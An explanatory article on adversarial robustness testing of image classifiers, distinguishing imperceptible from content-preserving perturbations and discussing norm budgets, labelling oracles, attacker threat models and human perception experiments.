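# Content-preserving and indistinguishable perturbations in adversarial robustness testing

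## What are indistinguishable and content-preserving changes?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "stop sign". The best ones are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. By about 2013 they had begun to match human accuracy on several standard tests. That same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a network labelled correctly and computed pixel changes too small for a person to notice that made the network label them wrongly. Goodfellow (2018) recounts in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier that year.

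Adversarial robustness research studies whether a model keeps giving correct answers when somebody tampers with its input. In the usual test, a tester changes an image with a known label and counts an error if the model no longer gives that label. This count is fair only if the label is still correct after the change. The label stays correct if the change is indistinguishable, meaning nobody can detect it, or content-preserving, meaning people can see it but the picture still shows the same thing. Papers often treat these two different conditions as one.

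### One photograph, three changes

Adding faint noise to a photograph of a goldfinch shifts the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small to see. Cropping the photograph so that the bird fills more of the frame makes a change that anyone comparing the two versions would notice at once. A third change replaces the bird with a pineapple and leaves the background alone. A model that stops answering "goldfinch" after the noise or the crop has made a mistake, but one that stops after the bird is replaced may well be right.

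Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) include such a pineapple picture in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made from a goldfinch photograph in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Next to it is the same photograph with random noise, chosen so that both changes are the same size by one standard measure of pixel difference. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. A test that limits changes by that measure alone must either accept both pictures or reject both.

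### The vocabulary of a robustness test

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the Szegedy paper, insists on a broad definition. The input need not come from a small change to a clean image. He counts his own phone snapshot of an apple in a mesh bag, an odd setting he sought out to fool the model, which tagged the photo only as "material". The attempt also doesn't have to succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for the result of making a small change to an image that the model had handled correctly. That change is called the *perturbation*.

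Judging whether a model has made an error requires a source of correct answers. Tramèr and colleagues call this source a *labelling oracle*, an idealised function $\mathcal{O}$ that returns the true label of any image, or "un-labelable" if none of the task's labels apply (for example, if the task is to read digits and the image shows static). No such function is available, so in their experiments they asked a group of people and accepted a new label when more than 70% agreed on it. Goodfellow cautions that although people are the best approximation available for recognising objects, they also fall for optical illusions, and he does not want human perception to be the definition of truth.

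A *pixel norm* measures how far apart two images are, number by number. A computer stores an image as a long list of values, commonly scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with one value for each colour at each pixel. Subtracting one list from the other gives a list of differences $\delta$. The two most common norms are the largest single difference and the ordinary Euclidean length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

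The *budget*, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest distance from the original that a test permits, and the set of all images within that distance is the norm ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual budgets. They are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm or 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in the L-infinity norm for ImageNet. Computers usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by up to eight levels.

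The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255, as the L-infinity budget allows, gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget, however, allows a single value to change by half the brightness range if no other value changes, which the L-infinity budget forbids. A model's robustness is therefore always relative to a particular set of changes.

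With these pieces the worst-case error of a model $f$ inside a norm ball is

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

Each image $x$ with label $y$, drawn from the test data $\mathcal{D}$, gets a score of 1 if at least one change $\delta$ within the budget makes the model answer something other than $y$, and 0 otherwise. The formula averages these scores over the images. *Robust accuracy* is one minus this average, the share of images on which the model gives the original label under every allowed change.

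The formula uses the original picture's label $y$ and does not include the oracle, so it assumes that $y$ is still the correct label for $x+\delta$. Tramèr and colleagues state explicitly that every perturbation within the budget must preserve the oracle's answer. If the budget is large enough to include the pineapple, the formula counts the answer "pineapple" as an error.

Finding the exact worst-case change is intractable for models of any useful size, so testers run attacks, which are programs that search for a damaging change. A typical attack works out which direction to nudge each pixel to raise the model's error, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. A successful attack shows that the model fails on that image, but when an attack is unsuccessful, a better one might still have succeeded. The reported robust accuracy is therefore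 an upper bound on the true value, and weak attacks can overestimate it substantially.

In response, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning, and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. In the CIFAR-10 ranking that Croce and colleagues published, the leading model, from March 2021, correctly classified 92.23% of unaltered images and had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at the 8/255 budget.

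### Five rules for an attacker

So far the limit on the attacker has been a number. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked what real attacker that number was meant to describe. They criticised papers proposing defences for mostly studying toy games unconnected to any specific security concern, and they set out five possible rules for what an attacker might be free to do. The rules differ in who chooses the starting input and what must be true of the final one.

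| Rule | Starting point | What must be true of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | The attacker receives it and has no choice | A person cannot detect any change from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The attacker receives it and has no choice | It clearly still shows the same particular thing |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything | It looks to a person like a genuine input |
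| Content-constrained input | Anything | It carries the content, or does the job, that the attacker needs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Nothing |

The second rule, content-preserving, is easy to confuse with the fourth, content-constrained. Under the content-preserving rule, a picture of a particular person must still show that person after the change, whereas the content-constrained rule lets the attacker use any picture with the required content, such as any picture of a cat.

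Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a rule in the name of security should describe at least one situation where it applies, and they offered several. Their example for content preservation is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. A program compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast and shuts down any that match, so the pirate alters the picture until the program misses it. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate a crop, a thick border or a camera pointed at a television, as long as they can follow the fight. Real pirates do make large, obvious alterations like these. In a nastier variant, someone posts intimate pictures of a victim by evading a social network's filter. The people who see these pictures are bystanders, but the constraint is the same, because a picture is useless to the harasser unless it clearly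 shows the victim.

Gilmer and colleagues' example of a non-suspicious attack targets a voice assistant. A voicemail or television advertisement contains sounds that the device interprets as a command to unlock a door or buy something, while a person in the room hears nothing unusual. They concede that this scenario assumes someone is in the room and the device does not announce aloud what it is about to do. Without those assumptions, the attacker has no reason to care how the recording sounds.

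Email spam and malware are the content-constrained cases, and both are much older than the research on small perturbations. A spammer who wants to advertise a product through an image attachment composes the image from scratch to get past the filter, so there is no original for it to resemble. A malware writer can rearrange the code in any way, provided the program still runs and does its damage. The last rule applies to a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. The thief can show the camera anything and doesn't need to convince a human observer.

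### Does any attacker need an invisible change?

The famous examples suggested the first rule, that nobody should be able to detect the attacker's changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would have to meet this requirement, and reported that they had found no compelling case. Being harder to notice often helps an attacker, because it makes the attack easier to deny and may keep it working for longer. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can generally make a visible one or start from a different picture.

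They also reviewed the examples that defence papers gave as motivation and found them unconvincing. The best known is a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car misreads. Knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning, and already happens. Similarly, a driver who wants to evade traffic cameras could smear mud on the licence plate instead of designing a perturbation for it. The Modern Descartes blog review *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) places both examples under the non-suspicious rule, which seems about right, since the sign and the plate only have to avoid attracting attention.

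Gilmer's group made its search in 2018, and others have since proposed candidates. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, answer the group directly with the case of ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The fixed starting point is realistic here because an advertising network has a particular ad to deliver and cannot keep drawing new ones until one gets past the blocker. The network can study the blocker at leisure, because the blocker runs on the user's own machine, and it wants the user to notice nothing. In their experiments, perturbed ads, logos and ordinary page content misled all seven visual detectors they attacked.

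This is a good case, though the part about obliviousness is weaker than the rest. Someone reading a web page never sees the unaltered ad, so they can't compare the two. The ad network needs an ad that looks normal and still sells the product. That is a demanding condition, but an ad with a slightly different tint would meet it, even though the difference would be visible side by side.

A more recent candidate involves paper ballots. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which someone who has gained control of a ballot printer adds faint noise to an empty bubble, so that a scanner based on machine learning reads it as filled. The noise has to be weak enough that a voter who inspects the ballot suspects nothing. The voter can compare the bubble with the other empty bubbles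 on the same sheet, which brings this case closer to true indistinguishability than the ad-blocker case. The researchers trained their own models and say they targeted none used in US elections.

Researchers still disagree about whether adversarial changes need to be imperceptible. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls imperceptibility crucial for practical attacks that must go unnoticed. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) counts the assumption of imperceptible changes among the main limitations of traditional research, because real adversaries don't have to make their changes imperceptible. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) seems more sensible in treating visible noise as something that raises the risk of detection, alongside image compression and automatic detectors as other ways for an attack to fail. On that view, stealth is a matter of degree and involves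 trade-offs, which is close to what Gilmer's group had said.

### Two different comparisons

If so few attackers need invisibility, the small budget in most robustness tests needs a different justification. Goodfellow's is that asking people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. If testers assume that every image close enough to a labelled goldfinch is also a goldfinch, they can reuse the label for all those images and grade the model automatically. Goodfellow calls this a toy game, useful for basic research but not a model of real attacks. The game is hard, and *Position* (2025) still describes progress on it as slow. Goodfellow also says the budget should be as large as possible while the class stays the same, and he calls it a common misconception that the point is to keep changes imperceptible.

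Croce and colleagues also describe their budgets as thresholds within which the true label should not change. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of a model that reads medical scans, merges content preservation with indistinguishability by presenting imperceptibility as the requirement that keeps an image's content unaltered. A change that nobody can detect does preserve content, because it cannot alter what people take the picture to show. But a change that preserves content may still be visible, and keeping to a customary budget does not guarantee that a change is invisible. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people did poorly at spotting small perturbations, but budgets as large as 8/255 could produce images that they noticed too easily.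 *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses budgets of 8/255 and larger and explicitly declines to call any of its perturbations imperceptible.

Indistinguishability and content preservation are different kinds of property, not different degrees of change. Indistinguishability is a relation between two images and an observer. To check it, somebody puts the original beside the altered version and looks for a difference. The result depends on how long they look and how hard they try, but not on what the picture depicts. To check content preservation, somebody has to know what the picture is for. The condition is $\mathcal{O}(x')=\mathcal{O}(x)$, where $x'$ is the changed image, and whether it holds depends on which labels the oracle can choose from. Cropping the goldfinch photograph preserves its content if the task is to name the bird,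 but not if the task is to say where in the frame the bird is. Replacing the goldfinch with another goldfinch preserves the content if the task is to name the species, but not if it is to recognise an individual bird.

### Sound rules and complete rules

A tester has to turn one of these notions into a *perturbation rule*, a condition that determines which changed images the test may use. Examples are "within 8/255 of the original in the L-infinity norm" and "any rotation of up to ten degrees". A rule is *sound* if it allows only changes that preserve content, and *complete* if it allows all such changes. Let $R(x)$ be the set of images that the rule allows for an original $x$, and let $S(x)$ be the set of all images to which the oracle gives the same label as to $x$. A sound rule has $R(x)\subseteq S(x)$ for every $x$, and a complete one has $S(x)\subseteq R(x)$ for every $x$.

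Soundness or completeness is easy to get on its own. A rule that allows only the unaltered photograph is sound, and a rule that allows every image is complete, but neither rule makes a useful test.

In the goldfinch example, the pineapple picture is at a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original, so a rule that permits an L2 distance of 19 allows it and is unsound. The rule is very likely incomplete too, because it would exclude the cropped picture. Cropping and enlarging moves the bird's outline onto different pixels, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images even a one-pixel shift is a large change in any pixel norm. Lowering the limit until only invisible noise is allowed excludes the pineapple picture and restores soundness, at least in this example, but it also excludes more of the harmless changes.

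Rules that don't use a norm can also be unsound or incomplete. "Any crop" is unsound because some crops cut the bird out of the picture. "Any crop that keeps the whole bird" is sound for the naming task but incomplete, because it leaves out noise and colour changes. If a tester could check indistinguishability, it would be a sound but very incomplete rule.

How much incompleteness matters depends on the attacker. A model that detects pirated boxing matches could have excellent robust accuracy under a rule that allows only invisible changes, and still fail when a pirate crops the video. Unsoundness is a fault regardless of the attacker, because it makes the test mark correct answers as wrong. A rule with neither fault would have to agree with the oracle about every possible picture, and nobody has a formula for that.

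## Why does no exact function decide whether an image change preserves content?

Gilmer and colleagues write that "there is no obvious function" that can determine whether a transformation preserves content or changes the input so much that a person would no longer recognise it. They still considered conditions such as content preservation the best basis for judging security, and they asked other researchers to develop better proxies for them. They added that even with a perfect function, testers would have to specify which inputs they expect the model to receive in use.

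Papers often use a symbol for the missing function without specifying how to compute it. *NAPPure* (2025), which is about cleaning up images after attacks that do more than add noise, lets the attacker choose a transformation's settings from a set $\Omega$, defined as the settings that keep the image's semantics unchanged. This definition reasonably describes what should be in the set, but it gives no way to check whether a particular setting belongs there.

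### The same two pictures can have two answers

Suppose someone recolours the goldfinch photograph so that the yellow feathers turn blue. This preserves the content if the task is to tell birds from dogs and cars, but probably not if the task is to name the species, because colour is one of the main things that distinguish a goldfinch from other finches. A function can't be right in both cases unless it receives the list of labels as well as the two pictures.

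Fewer changes preserve content when labels are finer. Every picture of a goldfinch is a picture of a bird, so the set $S(x)$ for the species task lies inside the set for the bird task. A rule that is sound for naming species is therefore sound for spotting birds, but the reverse doesn't hold. CIFAR-10 has a single class for birds, while ImageNet has separate classes for dozens of species, so a recolouring rule that is harmless on CIFAR-10 could produce wrong labels if testers reuse it on ImageNet.

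In some tasks, preserving content means preserving the answer to a question rather than a label. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes altering the images in school exercises to mislead AI systems that students might use to cheat. Students must still be able to do the exercise, so the altered image has to support the same answer. A smudge may be harmless in the margin but change the answer if it turns 3 cm into 8 cm. Three annotators judged whether the original and altered images in 300 pairs had the same answerable content, choosing "same", "unsure" or "different". Excluding the "unsure" judgements, 97.8% were "same".

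The answer also depends on who is looking. A casual viewer might still call the blue bird a goldfinch when a birdwatcher would not. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of attacks that have no pixel-norm limit, defines content preservation by what observers see. Let $h(x)$ be the label that a human annotator is most likely to give image $x$. A change from $x$ to $x'$ preserves content if $h(x')=h(x)$. This definition is clear, but it depends on the annotators as well as the two images. A different group, or the same group with less time, may have a different $h$.

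### Where does a 3 stop being a 3?

Gilmer and colleagues describe a continuum of image changes that begins with those nobody can detect. As the changes become more invasive, they eventually start to degrade the content. An exact function would have to decide, at every point on that continuum, whether the content is preserved.

A handwritten 3 can be turned into an 8 of the same size by changing one pixel at a time by one grey level. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each, so any picture can become any other in at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 such steps. Nobody could see the change made by a single step. But a function that assigns a definite answer to every picture must change its answer at some step between the 3 and the 8, and no person could explain why it should change there and not ten steps earlier.

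The oracle that Tramèr and colleagues define can return "un-labelable" for images that fall between a "3" and an "8". But this replaces one border with two, and the border between "3" and "un-labelable" is no sharper than the one between "3" and "8".

A vote does produce a border, but its position depends on the voting rule. Suppose 100 people look at a picture from the middle of the sequence, and 40 call it a 3, 35 call it an 8 and 25 say it is neither. The picture still has the content of the original 3 under the *SCOOTER* condition, because 3 is the most likely label. It has no agreed label under a rule that requires more than 70% agreement, like the one Tramèr and colleagues used before accepting a new label. Both rules are sensible, and a tester has to pick one.

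### An aligned distance gives a perfect classifier

Suppose a tester has fixed the labels, the observers and the voting rule, so the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ has a definite answer for every picture. A formula might still reproduce those answers. Tramèr and colleagues asked what such a formula would involve if it took the form of a distance, as most perturbation rules do.

They call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if, for any images $x$, $x_1$ and $x_2$,

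$$\mathcal{O}(x_1)=\mathcal{O}(x)\ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{O}(x_2)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)$$

An aligned distance places every picture with the same label as $x$ closer to $x$ than any picture with a different label. They prove in Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere.

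Alignment is a strong requirement, and Euclidean distance fails it even on simple drawings. A 1 drawn as a vertical white stroke on black, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, becomes a 7 when eight white pixels are added to the left of its top. The two drawings differ in eight pixels, so their Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.8$. If the 7 is moved one pixel left and one pixel down, it is still a 7, but it shares no white pixels with the unmoved 7. Each has 28 white pixels, so they differ in 56 places and their distance is $\sqrt{56}\approx 7.5$. The moved 7 is only $\sqrt{48}\approx 6.9$ from the 1, so Euclidean distance puts it closer to the wrong digit.

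An aligned distance would solve the task even with a nearest-neighbour classifier, about the simplest kind. It stores the original 1 and the original 7 as examples and gives any new picture the label of whichever is nearer. With Euclidean distance, this classifier labels the moved 7 as a 1.

With an aligned distance in place of the Euclidean one, the classifier labels the moved 7 correctly. The oracle gives the moved 7, $x$, the same label as the stored 7, $x_1$, and a different label from the stored 1, $x_2$. By the definition, $\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)$, so the classifier answers 7. The inequality holds for any picture the oracle calls a 7, even if it is slanted, thick or half the size of the stored one. The same argument works for a new 1, with the stored examples swapped. Two labelled pictures are therefore enough to classify every 1 and every 7 that anyone could draw,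 without training, and ten would be enough for all the digits.

The published proof is longer and uses infinite sequences of images and the limits of their distances. One step includes a strict inequality between two limits that doesn't follow, since $1-1/n < 1+1/n$ for every $n$ but both sides tend to 1. This error doesn't affect the result, because the definition applies directly to the stored examples. The classifier also fails to match the oracle on random static, because it still assigns a digit. Fixing this requires an additional "un-labelable" class with its own stored example.

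Conversely, a perfect classifier gives a crude but aligned distance, which is 0 between two pictures if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Every picture with the same label as $x$ is then closer to $x$ than any picture with a different label.

The same argument applies if the function outputs only yes or no for whether two pictures have the same content, rather than a distance. A tester could compare a new picture with the stored 1 and then with the stored 7. A yes would give the picture's label, and two noes would mean that it is neither digit. Any exact test of content preservation can therefore serve as a classifier for the same task.

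### What the observer treats as the same

A foldl.me blog post reviewing Gilmer and colleagues gives an informal version of this argument. The reviewer treats a change as content-preserving if the picture stays in its "perceptual equivalence class", the set of pictures that an outside observer who knows the task treats as the same. Defining the allowed changes therefore requires defining these classes. The reviewer asks whether that is any easier than reverse-engineering the representations the observer uses to do the task. If it isn't, finding the right perturbation rule is as hard as learning the right model.

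This restates the lemma in more psychological terms, but it requires slightly too much. Describing the classes requires knowing the observer's answers, but not the mental processes that produce them. An equivalence class also needs a sharp boundary, and the sequence from 3 to 8 shows that perception doesn't have one.

An earlier attempt to build the observer into the mathematics came from Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*. They objected that existing definitions of an adversarial example had overlooked the oracle. Theirs is a process that generates the true labels for one particular task, with finite knowledge and no noise. They split it into two stages. A function $g_2$ extracts the features of the picture that matter for the task, and a simple decision then turns those features into a label. For a model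 $f_1$ and an oracle $f_2$, an adversarial example made from $x$ is a picture $x'$ such that

$$f_1(x')\neq f_1(x),\qquad d_2\big(g_2(x),g_2(x')\big)<\delta_2,\qquad f_2(x')=f_2(x)$$

The middle condition measures closeness in the oracle's features instead of in pixels. People who read digits ignore the background, so changing a background pixel doesn't change $g_2$, and two different pictures can be at distance zero. Mathematicians call such a distance a pseudometric. The 0-or-1 distance in the proof of Lemma 4 is also a pseudometric.

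Wang and colleagues note that most earlier work left out the third condition by assuming that pictures close to each other have the same true label with probability 1. They defend this assumption by arguing that the border between two classes has no volume. The border itself may have none, but the band of pictures within a fixed distance of it usually does, so keeping the condition seems safer.

Wang and colleagues use this definition to say when a model is robust. Except for pictures on the model's own decision border, it is enough that any two pictures close together in the oracle's features are also close together in the model's. A single unnecessary feature can make a model fail this condition. If a model that reads digits also responds to the brightness of the background, an attacker can change the brightness until the model's answer flips, while a person's answer stays the same. A model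 can have this weakness even if it is perfectly accurate on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues also claim that the condition is necessary, but their proof of this assumes that pictures far apart in the model's features must have different labels, which is often untrue.

The framework identifies the distance a tester should use but doesn't provide it. Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that if anyone could easily model the oracle, machine learning would be unnecessary. For images, they drew on neuroscience to answer that the human visual system passes a picture through a series of brain areas and then seems to make a fairly simple decision, which fits their two stages. But this describes only the general structure of $g_2$ and gives no function that anyone can run on a photograph. They concede that it is difficult to express the oracle's features as a formula when the oracle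 is a person.

### Equally hard does not mean impossible

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance function that decides exactly whether a change preserves content could be used to solve the classification task, and vice versa. This lemma is weaker than their conclusion that "in general we cannot hope to have such a distance function", because both problems might be solvable. The lemma also doesn't address running time, and a test as hard as the task may be perfectly usable if the tester can wait for the result.

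In artificial tasks, an exact function exists because a researcher wrote it. In one theoretical model that Tramèr and colleagues use, an input is a list of numbers that starts with 1/2 or −1/2, and the true label is the sign of that first number. A change preserves the label exactly when that sign stays the same. Changing each number by less than 1/2 cannot flip the sign, so a budget below 1/2 per number is sound for inputs in that model. It is still incomplete because it excludes larger changes to the other numbers, which never affect the label.

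*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) also uses a simplified setting, in which it separates "oracle-invariant" perturbations, which leave the true label unchanged, from "oracle-sensitive" ones, which change it. In that setting, attacks on an ordinary model exploit spurious features and preserve the label, whereas attacks on a robust model alter features strongly tied to the label. If the same is true of photographs, an unsound rule for judging whether content is preserved becomes more harmful as models improve. However, researchers can't specify in advance which features determine a photograph's label, as they can in the simplified setting.

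Malware is a more practical exception. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, describes an attack on programs that learn to detect malicious PDF files. A file's content here is what it does to the victim's computer. The attack inserts, deletes and replaces pieces of a file, then opens each variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on a virtual machine to check whether it is still malicious. It discards variants that are not and keeps modifying the rest until one evades the detector. One insertion was enough to evade detection for 162 of the 500 starting files.

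Under what Evans calls the "oracle" definition of an adversarial example, the variant has to behave like the original but needn't resemble it in any other way, so no distance limits the search. He contrasts this with the distance-based definition, which assumes that small changes never alter the true class. He sorted the papers at the workshop where he was speaking and found that six used the distance-based definition and three used the oracle-based one.

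Running a file in a virtual machine can reveal whether it is malicious, but Wang and colleagues say this is too slow and expensive to do for every file, so people use a faster learned detector and accept some mistakes. A tester can still use the virtual machine as an oracle to grade the detector. This oracle isn't exact either, since it compares a record of network activity and not everything the program might do, but it is close enough to be useful.

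For images, the slow oracle is a group of people. They can judge a few hundred altered pictures, but not the thousands of candidates an attack may try for every test image. Replacing the people with a good classifier would make the test fast, but it would also introduce that classifier's mistakes, which an attack is designed to find. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is awkward to judge a model's robustness with another model of the same kind.

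### A benchmark can stay close to home

An aligned distance has to be correct for every pair of images, however different they are. A benchmark starts from a fixed set of labelled images, so its rule only has to be correct for images close to those. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "label propagation" for reusing an image's label for its close neighbours. This covers a tiny fraction of all possible images, and it is difficult to grade a model automatically on the rest.

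How far the label can safely spread depends on the picture. Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation of an image $x$ with label $y$, where $\bot$ stands for "un-labelable":

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

A perturbation within a budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ can't move the image into another class, but it could still make the image unreadable. The formula omits that case by design, so a strictly sound budget may have to be smaller.

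A tester who stays within this limit can't use some harmless changes, as the drawing of a 1 shows. Adding eight pixels turns it into a 7, so its $\varepsilon^*$ is at most $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.8$ in Euclidean distance. Moving the 1 sideways by one pixel leaves it a 1 but switches 20 pixels off and 20 on, a distance of $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3$, so any Euclidean budget large enough to include the shift also includes the 7.

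An extremely cautious rule would allow only a change of one grey level in one pixel. A tester can be confident, without knowing anything about vision, that such a change preserves the content of an ordinary photograph of a goldfinch or a clearly written 3. But the rule doesn't hold for every starting image. The sequence from 3 to 8 consists entirely of such changes, and at least one of them crosses a border. The rule works in a benchmark because the test images are normally well away from any border, and people had no trouble labelling them. If a dataset contains ambiguous images, the tester should remove them or accept that even tiny changes may make their labels wrong.

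Such a rule is also nearly useless. It allows at most 1,568 altered versions of an MNIST digit, each with one pixel raised or lowered by one level, and a model that handles them all could still fail on a digit moved slightly to the left. The tester can build a more useful rule without solving the whole problem by adding other kinds of change, such as small shifts and slight rotations, and checking each kind separately. Combining two sound rules gives another sound rule, provided that the tester applies only one of the changes to each image.

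Completeness can't grow in the same way, because a complete rule has to include every change that preserves content. Starting from fewer images doesn't make this easier. Even for just two pictures, one of a 1 and one of a 7, a sound and complete rule would have to allow the 7 to change into every possible picture of a 7, in any handwriting and at any size, and likewise for the 1. A new picture could then be classified by checking which of the two sets contains it. Anyone who had such a rule in a form fast enough to run could use it in place of the model they meant to test.

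## How can "indistinguishable" be defined and measured?

A definition of indistinguishability has to specify who is looking, what they get to see and how often they must be right to count as detecting the change. It doesn't depend on the task, as content preservation does, so it seems easier to test. But psychologists, statisticians and cryptographers each define it differently, and the same change can be indistinguishable under one definition and not under another.

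### Picking the altered picture out of a pair

The psychological definition of "indistinguishable" uses an experiment called a two-alternative forced choice. A person sees the original photograph and the altered one in random order and has to pick the altered one, guessing if necessary. Someone who can't detect the change will be right half the time.

The usual model of the experiment assumes that each picture gives the viewer an internal reading of how altered it looks. The reading varies a little from one look to the next, even if the picture stays the same. Suppose the readings for the two pictures follow bell curves of equal width, with the altered picture's curve centred higher. The *sensitivity index*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres divided by the standard deviation of either curve. The viewer picks the picture with the higher reading. In these units,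 the difference between the two readings has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the proportion of correct answers is

$$PC=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For d′ = 1 the formula gives $\Phi(0.707)\approx 0.76$, so the viewer is right about 76% of the time.

The *just noticeable difference* is the smallest change that a person detects reliably, but researchers set different cut-offs for "reliably". *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, a study of depth perception, uses d′ = 1, or 76% correct. *Temporal information loss in the macaque early visual system* uses 82% correct, or d′ = 1.27. People can still detect some changes below these cut-offs at rates well above chance. The table shows the model's predictions for a viewer who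 compares a pair of pictures and for one who sees a single picture and has to say whether it is altered.

| d′ | Correct with a pair | Correct with one picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 93% |

The score drops further if the viewer has to say whether two things are the same or different. For that task, a hearing study, *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises*, puts d′ = 1 at only about 55% correct. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) used a task of this kind. Fifty people recruited online saw two images in sequence and had up to ten seconds to say whether the images were completely identical. A score near guessing in such a task, such as 55%, could mean that the change is just noticeable.

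No experiment of this kind can show that d′ is exactly zero. With d′ = 0.1, a viewer picks correctly from a pair 53% of the time, and it takes roughly 2,500 trials to have a good chance of distinguishing that from guessing. When a paper reports chance performance, d′ is probably small, but how large it could still be depends on the number of trials.

### Who is looking, and at what?

Experimenters differ a lot in how much help they give the viewer. In the laboratory study in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), participants knew that the original was always on the left of the screen and the attacked image on the right. They rated the damage on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". Participants could compare the two images directly, but their ratings were opinions. The study couldn't test whether someone who reported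 a difference really saw one, because participants already knew which image was altered.

Other studies show people one image at a time. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper about attacks on models that read images and text together, showed people 25 attacked and 25 clean images and asked them to label each one. People flagged 42% of the attacked images at a budget of 16 levels out of 255, and 27.4% at a budget of 8. The paper concludes that 58% of the attacked images pass human inspection at the larger budget. That figure means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that people flagged. If people also flag 42% of the clean images, they can't tell the two kinds apart, and d′ is 0. If they flag only 5% of the clean images, d′ is about 1.4, well past a just noticeable difference.

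The experiment in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* falls somewhere in between. Its 330 participants also judged single images, after seeing one clean and one heavily altered example. But each person's 50 images were ten photographs, each in five versions, one clean and four altered with different budgets, so an attentive participant could compare an image with another version seen earlier.

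A forced choice with the original available is the harder test for an attacker to pass. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) studies noise meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Participants compared 30 pairs of original and altered portraits for each noise budget, with three possible answers. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, about the rate expected from guessing, and 60.8% of the time at 8/255. The paper describes the second result as threshold-level discrimination with partial detection. That result is nearly twice the chance rate, so 8/255, the customary budget for CIFAR-10, cannot safely be called imperceptible on high-resolution faces.

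Viewing time and motivation also matter, as Gilmer and colleagues note. We can use the model to estimate the effect of time roughly. If each look gives an independent reading, $n$ looks multiply d′ by $\sqrt n$, so four looks turn a d′ of 0.5 into a d′ of 1. Motivation matters partly because it changes how readily a viewer reports a change. A ballot inspector who expects fraud will flag more bubbles than one who doesn't, catching more altered ones but also raising more false alarms. A forced choice removes this effect because the viewer must pick one picture either way, but a bored viewer may still look carelessly.

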